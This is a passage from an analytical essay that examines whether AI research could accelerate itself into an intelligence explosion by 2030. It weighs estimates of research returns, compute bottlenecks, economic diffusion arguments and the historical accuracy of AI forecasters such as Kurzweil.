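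The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because every time in the table is proportional to it. If a company suddenly had so many AI researchers that the first doubling took one month, r = 1.2 would give an infinity after nine months. Even with r = 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months before the slowdown became obvious, so the transition could be abrupt without a self-sustaining explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore also models the initial jump in research speed and the distance to the limits of software.

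### Estimates of the returns

The most detailed estimates come from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. They compared improvements in several kinds of software with the research that went into them. Their best data were for Stockfish, a chess program, for which they estimated returns to research of 0.825. Their estimates for the other kinds of software had very wide ranges.

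| Field | 90% interval for the returns |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under given constraints | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The interval lies entirely above 1 only for SAT solvers. In computer vision, the field on this list closest to modern AI, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last at the low end of the interval. At the high end, if the first doubling takes one year, growth reaches infinity after three years.

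Modellers have drawn optimistic conclusions from these data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, uses default returns of 1.25. It attributes this figure to Erdil and colleagues for software in general, with computer chess as one of the examples, but their estimate for chess was below 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden say that both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the papers' conclusions are not independent confirmation.

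The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. We can try this on Thorstad's own example. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew roughly eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That gives returns of about 5. Research on chips became much less productive, as Thorstad says, but the chips improved so much faster than effort grew that a fully self-improving chip industry would have exploded. (No such industry exists, and factories take years to build.)

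The example also shows an error by Nick Bostrom, who made a well-known case for an intelligence explosion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Harris, Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If that were true, r would be infinite and each doubling would take half as long as the last. But Thorstad is right that the effort was growing quickly.

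But Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing growth rates probably overestimates the returns substantially in computer chess. Past researchers also had more and more computing power. If some of their progress came from that, a loop with a fixed number of chips would have lower returns than the historical record suggests.

The table also leaves out duplication. Two teams often try the same idea, so twice as many researchers may achieve less than twice as much. If doubling the researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one becomes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)). The threshold is still r = 1, but a smaller λ brings the ratio closer to 1. With the returns of 1.25 in *GATE*, no duplication and a first doubling that takes 12 months, growth reaches infinity after about eight years. With λ at 0.4, the value used in the same calculation, it takes more than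 18 years.

### Would the experiments run out of chips?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If a thousand new AI researchers have to share the same chips, they may spend most of their time waiting for results.

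Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. In their basic model, the two are strong substitutes. Researchers can make up for having fewer chips by choosing experiments more carefully, so the loop of AI improving AI could keep accelerating. In their alternative model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. This makes thinking and computing strong complements, so ten times as many researchers with the same chips would achieve little more. Whitfill and Wu stress that their data were limited, especially on wages and research computing. In a later paper with Cunningham and others, they describe the findings as inconclusive.

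Eth and Davidson consider this bottleneck and a related one, the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. They think there may be ways around both. In a forum post about their paper, they point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If a run that once took three months takes three weeks, the loop runs faster and the same chips can run more experiments.

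This reply works if smaller experiments are as informative as larger ones. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, but some improvements appear only in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more computing, and a software loop would stall. But companies may have discovered methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed number of chips, they would have a strong reason to look for other methods.

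Holding the number of chips fixed also understates what could happen in practice, because better AI brings in money that pays for more chips. Chips take time to make, so this wider loop is slower, but if a lack of experiments were holding back progress, it could supply the chips to run more of them before the software loop faded out.

### What if AI can do only part of the research?

The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research, but people are automating research piece by piece. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work that a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

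Most earlier models measure research in interchangeable units, so in them enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In Tadepalli's model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and those tasks limit total research output. The limit depends on how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. With his value for this, if AI can do half the tasks, output can never exceed about six times what people would achieve alone, even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times, but it would be only ten times, which is Thorstad's figure, if tasks could not make up for one another at all. The strength of the bottleneck is therefore very sensitive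 to the value chosen.

Greater capability raises the ceiling, and greater efficiency supplies the labour needed to approach it. A self-sustaining explosion requires returns above 1 for both. Based partly on METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw random values from the ranges for each input.

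The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% therefore reflects our uncertainty about the outcome rather than a measured frequency.

The model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and training. A shortage of chips for that work could stop an explosion that occurs in the simulations. An explosion in Tadepalli's sense also need not be abrupt. Under the simple formula from earlier, with returns of 1.07 and a first doubling that takes a year, software takes eight years to become a thousand times more efficient. A sudden transition by 2030 would require a much faster start or returns well above the central estimate.

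### Evidence from inside the companies

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies themselves or from surveys of people who use AI at work. Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures.

| Figure from 2026 | Who reported it | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024 | Anthropic | More code does not mean equally more progress |
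| Staff using Claude Mythos Preview felt about four times as productive | Anthropic | People can misjudge their own speed |
| Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025 | Anthropic | A better decision may save an hour or a month |
| The share of research computing devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months | OpenAI | The share must have started at 1% or less |
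| Technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times | Workers, in a METR survey | It covers their own tasks, not whole projects |

All five rely on some form of self-reporting. They point in the same direction, but none gives a value for r or shows that the loop can sustain itself. Ramez Naam's analysis of OpenAI's task results is less encouraging.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large the effect of AI on research would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient software. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

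They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate the third number at 6.5. The condition is then

1 × (increase in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1,

so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this model, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

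The actual productivity gain seems to be less than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for experienced programmers. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, though it was getting stronger.

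The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% meets the condition. If AI only doubles productivity, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, the gain is about 4% per point and the condition fails at either threshold. The returns are also calculated by dividing growth rates, a method that Erdil and colleagues found unreliable for chess.

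METR's study of Anthropic, published two months later, suggests a stronger loop. But the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project inferred from it averages only about 3% per point over the same 16 points. To reach 15%, almost the whole speed-up would have to have come with the last four points. That is possible, because AI seems to have become useful for research rather suddenly, but nobody has published the data to check it. A large speed-up also need not sustain itself. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast and the next model adds no further speed-up, progress continues at the higher speed until harder problems slow it down.

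### Bursts and narrow progress

AI may also help with some parts of research much more than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them practically free. The total cost halves, but the other process now accounts for nearly all of it, so the spurt ends. Some improvements are also limited. If a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, nobody can more than double that efficiency. A few months of very rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had begun.

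The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. A system could become extraordinarily good at making AI software more efficient while improving little at medicine, management or law. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, especially in fields where a computer can quickly check the answer. Chalmers argued in 2010 that if programming ability explodes, other abilities will explode only to the extent that they depend on it or on the capacity to create systems that have them.

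A narrow acceleration, however fast, would fall short of human-level AI, and much further short of the singularity Vinge described. But it could still lead there. A system working only to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples or keep learning while in use. Companies could then train it for the jobs the narrow acceleration left out.

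## Could AI surpass people by 2030 without transforming the world that fast?

It could, because a laboratory can finish an AI system years before hospitals, courts and factories reorganise to use it. Some critics accept that AI may become far more capable and dispute only how fast society will change in response. Dario Amodei, who expects powerful AI very soon, partly agrees with them. They disagree mainly about whether the delay will last a few years or several decades.

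### Invention, application and diffusion

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in detail for a long delay in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as normal. By calling AI "normal", they mean that people can stay in control of it and that its largest economic and social effects will take decades. They call this the median outcome but give no probabilities.

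They separate three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through firms, governments and households, which often have to change how they work first. If a laboratory builds a model that reads X-rays better than any radiologist, someone still has to build a product that works with a hospital's records, and the hospital has to decide who signs the report and who is liable for a mistake. Releasing an even better model a month later would not speed up any of these steps.

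Narayanan and Kapoor think safety limits how fast AI can be developed and adopted wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Safety has also slowed the development of self-driving cars. They improve with experience, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned chess in hours by playing against itself. But AlphaZero could lose games without hurting anyone, while developers can't let cars crash thousands of times to learn, so self-driving cars have taken more than two decades.

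Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most organisations still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. But complex models often predict people's lives little better than simple ones, so these organisations may have lost little by waiting, which makes the review weaker evidence that useful AI spreads slowly.

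Electricity is a better example of a technology whose effects depended on how quickly organisations changed. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they laid out whole factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more freedom. Firms had to find out by experiment what worked in each industry.

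The law can slow diffusion even when the technology works. For example, an AI system cannot replace a medical researcher unless society allows it to run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think society should not allow this. Privacy rules also limit what companies can learn from one hospital and apply in the next.

### Could AI do the adapting itself?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a good reply in a 2024 essay. He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a company much as a new employee does. Firms would not need to reorganize to use it, just as they don't when they hire an accountant. If AI can read old emails, attend meetings and ask colleagues how things work, it can pick up much of the unwritten knowledge whose lack slows adoption today. Firms might go quickly from barely using AI to using it everywhere, because later systems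 would need far less preparation than earlier ones.

This reply works best for remote office work in lightly regulated industries. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change. But a drop-in worker would still need a licence to practise medicine, and an employer may not want a worker it cannot hold responsible. *AI 2027* deals with this by having governments create special economic zones with few rules, where superintelligent AI directs the building of robot factories. Governments sometimes act quickly enough for this, as in wartime, but the forecast then depends on politics as well as AI.

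In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, an interview by Mounk, the philosopher Dan Williams expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time, though he stresses how uncertain this is. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she argues that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, because AI might still change what it means to be human more than anything before it. She is right that the speed of a change is separate from its size, but only the speed is in dispute for a forecast of 2030.

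Harm could also come faster than benefits. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without waiting for the hospital to approve the technology. We therefore can't infer much from slow diffusion about how soon AI could do serious damage. They think that depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

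Their view of self-improving AI has shifted a little. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one from recursive self-improvement. This makes his position depend more on whether AI research can accelerate itself, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In another 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he repeated that the effects would take decades, not months or years.

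### Thinking is not enough

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named a related error "thinkism" in 2008. Porcino's *Kevin Kelly on Thinkism* summarises Kelly's point as the claim that we cannot solve problems just by thinking about them. Kelly was mainly criticising the hope that a superhuman AI would quickly defeat ageing. Nobody can work out why cells age just by reading the existing literature, however cleverly, because much of the necessary information is not in it. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on cells, mice and patients take time.

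As a hypothetical example, suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven years to test in trials. An AI that could design the drug instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. The total would fall further only if AI also shortened the trials, or made some of them unnecessary by picking drugs more likely to work.

Kelly's objection weakens Vernor Vinge's argument that superhuman minds would advance rapidly because they could run simulations quickly. A simulation can replace an experiment only when we know the rules well enough to simulate them. We do for chess and for most computer programs, but not for ageing. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, often saves biologists months of laboratory work. But DeepMind trained it on well over a hundred thousand structures that biologists had spent about half a century working out by experiment.

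Amodei accepted much of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the October 2024 essay where he described powerful AI. He wrote that experiments on living things can go only as fast as the organisms do, that some experiments cannot start until others finish, and that laws and habits slow progress. But he thought intelligence would increasingly overcome these limits. He argued that a small number of gifted people make many of the important discoveries in biology, often with tools that others could have invented years earlier, so millions of AIs working tirelessly could make many more. He guessed that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

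That would be a huge change, but even on Amodei's figures most of it would come after 2030. If powerful AI arrived in early 2027, the century of medical progress he expects within five to ten years would be complete between 2032 and 2037. His tenfold speed-up is also a guess, since he did not calculate how much of the delay in biology comes from a shortage of ideas and how much from waiting for results.

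### The tasks that stay slow

Economists describe the same problem in terms of tasks that complement one another. Suppose each chair a firm makes takes one hour of office work and one hour of carpentry, so 50 office workers and 50 carpenters make 50 chairs an hour. AI then does all the office work for free. If the office workers retrain as carpenters, the firm makes 100 chairs an hour. If they can't, it still makes 50, and the owners only save on wages. However good the AI becomes at office work, output can't rise above 100 chairs an hour until somebody speeds up the carpentry.

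In general, if a share a of all tasks becomes free, the rest cannot be sped up and the proportions are fixed, output can grow at most by a factor of

1/(1 − a).

The table shows this limit and the yearly growth it allows, depending on how long the automation takes.

| Share of tasks that become free | Largest possible increase in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 30 years |
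|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

Proportions are seldom completely fixed. People can buy more of what has become cheap and less of what has not, such as more video calls and fewer flights. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions. For values below 1, the limit becomes

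[1/(1 − a)]^(1/(1−σ)).

If σ is 0.5, the limits in the table are squared, so freeing half of all tasks can at most quadruple output, and freeing 90% can raise it at most a hundredfold. If σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the weakest sector will limit long-term growth. The table supports them as long as large parts of the economy are hard to automate. Human-level AI covers only intellectual tasks, so carpentry, nursing and building would still limit total output until robots could do them too. But if AI and robots took over 90% of tasks within ten years, growth would far exceed anything a rich country has known, even with fixed proportions. How fast output rises to the limit set by a bottleneck therefore depends on how quickly AI and robots are adopted.

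### A knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin applied similar reasoning to computers in *Singularity draft review*, his October 2005 review of Ray Kurzweil's book. He thought only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously, and asked what would happen if computing kept getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. One possibility was that people would do mostly what they already did with computers, only faster and almost for free, so computing would contribute less and less to growth. The other was that digital technology would take over one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computers. This had already happened in communications, where Quiggin estimated that technology had improved by 4 or 5% a year for decades and then by 70% a year from around 1990.

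Which case we get depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, ε. If the price p falls, the amount people buy rises in proportion to p^(−ε), so the amount they spend is proportional to

p^(1−ε).

Suppose computing starts at 3% of the economy and its price falls a thousandfold while spending on everything else stays the same. With ε at 1.5, spending on computing rises about 32-fold and its share reaches roughly half the economy. With ε at 0.5, the share falls to about 0.1%. The share remains small but steady only if ε stays very close to 1, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". He suggested ε might stay near 1 because other problems may become like weather forecasting once people have solved the easy parts. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes many times more computing than the last.

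In 2005 Quiggin put the elasticity slightly above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near but would not rule out unprecedented growth, and he thought even a small probability of it was worth planning for. He reposted the review in 2012, and again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away" (Quiggin, 2026).

The review's subtitle is stronger than its argument supports. Quiggin's argument is about how cheaper computing affects the economy, and it gives no date for superhuman AI. If the elasticity were below 1, AI could become superhuman in 2028 and economic growth might hardly change. Since 2005, spending on computing for AI has risen sharply as the price of computing has fallen, as we would expect if the elasticity were above 1. However, much of that money comes from companies building data centres for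 customers they hope to have later.

Quiggin also complained that progress in technology outside computing had become very slow. Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from the publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to arrive by steamship. A reader replied that the delay was legal rather than technological, since Quiggin could have had the book sooner if it had a local publisher or could be lawfully downloaded. That reply strengthens the case for slow diffusion, because the technology for sending a book instantly already existed.

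### Looking for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics, proposed ways to test whether such an acceleration had begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, he modelled an economy in which computers and software can increasingly replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, investment in information technology eventually makes the whole economy grow faster and faster. He then looked for signs of this, mostly in American data from before 2020. His main tests were these:

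| Sign of an approaching singularity | Why it would matter | Did he find it? |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest | Cheap information goods are replacing other goods | No |
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Innovation is spreading through the economy | No |
| The owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Machines are replacing workers | Yes |
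| Capital grows faster than output | Firms are building up machines much faster than before | No |
| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Investment is moving to the part that improves fastest | Yes |
| Wages rise faster and faster | Each worker has far more capital to work with | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two signs he found would have taken about a century, at their existing pace, to reach the levels his model requires. One of them, the rise in capital's share of income, also has other possible causes, such as large firms facing less competition. His tests are a good check on claims that the acceleration has already started, but they could easily miss one that starts suddenly. For example, productivity figures from 2015 cannot be used to predict whether an AI system will first become able to do most office work in 2028.

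In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are more open to such a change. They define explosive growth as growth ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies, or roughly 20 to 30% a year. The case for it relies on the old loop in which more people produce more ideas and more ideas support more people, except that the added people are AI workers instead of children. Erdil and Besiroglu analysed a dozen arguments for and against, and found many of the objections too vague. Critics say that physical limits or scarce inputs such as land will stop the acceleration, but seldom calculate how much acceleration those limits would still allow.

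They estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Spreading that 50% evenly from 2024 to 2100 gives less than 5% by the end of 2030. They did not make this calculation, and someone who expects human-level AI soon would put more of the probability in the early years. They also warned against placing much confidence in their estimate, partly because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been tested.

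### What the economic data show so far

Americans took up generative AI faster than personal computers, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. It found that 40% of adults were using generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more to try than a chatbot, and that most people used AI only occasionally.

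Counting users therefore exaggerates the effect on the economy. Although 40% of adults used AI, they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. Those figures imply that AI made the assisted hours about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%.

Test scores can also exaggerate how useful AI is at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam for American lawyers, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while preparing a legal filing takes judgement that is hard to grade. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that when professionals tried AI in realistic work, the benefit was typically modest, and AI mostly helped people rather than replacing them. Those trials used weaker systems than those available in 2026,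 so the benefit may be larger now.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in their May 2026 essay, noted that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. But a year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had reported substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, occupations too small to affect the national averages much.

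Narayanan and Kapoor would expect figures like these, but so would most people who forecast rapid change. In *AI 2027*, the economy changes most after AI has taken over AI research, so an ordinary economy in 2026 is compatible with the scenario. National statistics are also too coarse to help much in deciding between these views. An extra half percentage point of productivity growth could come from AI, an economic recovery or an error that statisticians later correct.

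The two sides disagree about how long society will take to absorb AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. So far, organisations have had only less capable systems to absorb. It is also still early by the critics' own comparison with electricity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. Four years after Edison opened his power station in 1882, the factories that would make electricity profitable were still decades away.

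## How reliable have forecasters of advanced AI been, and what do they expect now?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and nearly all the dates that have passed were too early. But more recently, panels of experts have underestimated how much AI would advance over the next few months. Current median forecasts range from 2028 to 2116, largely because the forecasters were answering different questions.

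To compare believers with sceptics, we have to apply the same rules to both. If we count a forecast as correct when the event comes three years late, we should also excuse a sceptic who said "not before 2025" about something that happened in 2022. Sceptics who never give a date or a figure can't be proved wrong, so their lack of errors isn't evidence that they are reliable. Theodore Modis did give figures, for Internet use and transistors, and was badly wrong, so scepticism alone does not make a forecaster reliable.

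### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used those dates to test the common suspicions that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away and that they expect it to arrive just before they die.

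Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and used the date unchanged if the predicted machine was somewhat below or above human level. The median was 2030. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of his data, the median is 2033 if we use the last year in which each forecaster thought AI unlikely, and 2037 if we use the first year in which they thought it likely.

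About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Two famous forecasts fit this pattern. Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017 under Armstrong's midpoint rule, 24 years after his essay, and Ray Kurzweil's 2029 is 24 years after his 2005 book. A date that far away is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Charles Platt had suspected something similar when he complained to Vinge about thirty-year forecasts.

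The pattern does not show that any particular forecast is wrong. A forecast made in 2010 that AI was twenty years away may turn out to be right, even though the same forecast made in 1970 was wrong. But Armstrong and Sotala thought the newer predictions probably had the same errors as the old ones, because the 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread of predicted waiting times to the rest.

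AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this comparison is biased. Suppose ten people in 1975 predicted AI in 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years. By 2012, only the seven predictions of 35 years or less had failed. Their average waiting time was 20 years, compared with 27.5 for all ten. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waiting times than the rest, even if people never change how far ahead they place AI. If the two groups have similar waiting times, people have probably changed how far ahead they place it.

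### Were the experts any better?

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, rested on a misreading of their own spreadsheet. Grace (2016) reported the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they thought identified experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Vinge's source Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups.

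Armstrong then redid the analysis with four groups. The table combines his results with the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which cover only predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
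| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". We can't tell from this who is right. Researchers who work on human-level AI may expect it sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon. The same doubt applies to people who run AI companies and, in reverse, to people who have built careers on criticising them.

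Armstrong and Sotala also gave a more general reason to distrust the dates experts predict for human-level AI, and the spreadsheet error does not affect it. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but nobody has yet seen human-level AI arrive.

They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". People can estimate fairly well how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, such as finishing a video game, but they can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Fourteen years later, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Anyone who extrapolates from computing power to human-level AI is treating AI as grind,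 and needs to show that it requires no new insight.

### Do people predict AI in time to save themselves?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk, she plotted the dates they gave for this against the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, the years matched for each of them.

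Kevin Kelly, who later criticised "thinkism", retold this story in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime, and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. Kelly's evidence was weak. Maes had not kept her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the singularity himself and found that half of them fell before the forecaster's death, assuming that everyone lived to 100. On that assumption, any date a 45-year-old predicts within the next 55 years fits the law. Kelly did not find that the dates clustered near the end of people's lives, the pattern that had made Maes's observation striking.

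Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, put the arrival of AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a related test. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, older people would predict much shorter waits. For example, a thirty-year-old might say fifty years and a seventy-year-old ten. In the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, or practically zero.

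These tests cover human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that the law could still hold for mind uploading or the singularity. Kurzweil, who hopes to live indefinitely, would be 97 in 2045. Vinge would have been 85 for most of 2030, but two cases are far too few to test the law.

### Kurzweil marks his own work

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He added the first two groups to give himself a score of 86%.

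Armstrong asked nine volunteers to grade the same predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. He reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that they gave a far lower score, and that a second group of volunteers was even harsher. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results from another 34 people who graded the predictions for 2019 in 2020.

| Graders | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
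|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group of volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil reached his higher score partly by reading his own words generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and as evidence he mentioned jackets with pockets for gadgets and music players that people clipped to their blouses. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and noting that a processor with several cores could count as several computers.

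Kurzweil had a better argument about timing. He had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops by 2009, and when he wrote his review in 2010, IBM was building one to start work in 2012. It would be nearly eight times as fast as the best machine then running. Eightfold growth is only three doublings, so a critic can call the prediction wrong by a large factor while Kurzweil calls it a few years late, and both are describing the same error. Counting the years makes more sense for a forecast about when something will happen, but the prediction for 2009 was still wrong.

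Kurzweil applied the same tolerance to the Turing test. In a film he was making, a machine fails the test in 2029, losing him his bet with Mitch Kapor, but a machine passes in 2033. He argued that his vision of the future would still be essentially correct. That seems fair if his opponents expect machines to need centuries, but much less fair if they expect a machine to pass in 2035.

### How to score 34% or 78% with the same predictions

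A forecaster's score can depend as much on the rules for partial credit as on the predictions. Suppose a forecaster makes many predictions, each with three independent parts, and every part has a 70% chance of being right. Grading each part on its own gives an expected score of 70%. If all three parts must be right, the expected score falls to 0.7³, or 34%. If two correct parts are enough, it rises to 78%.

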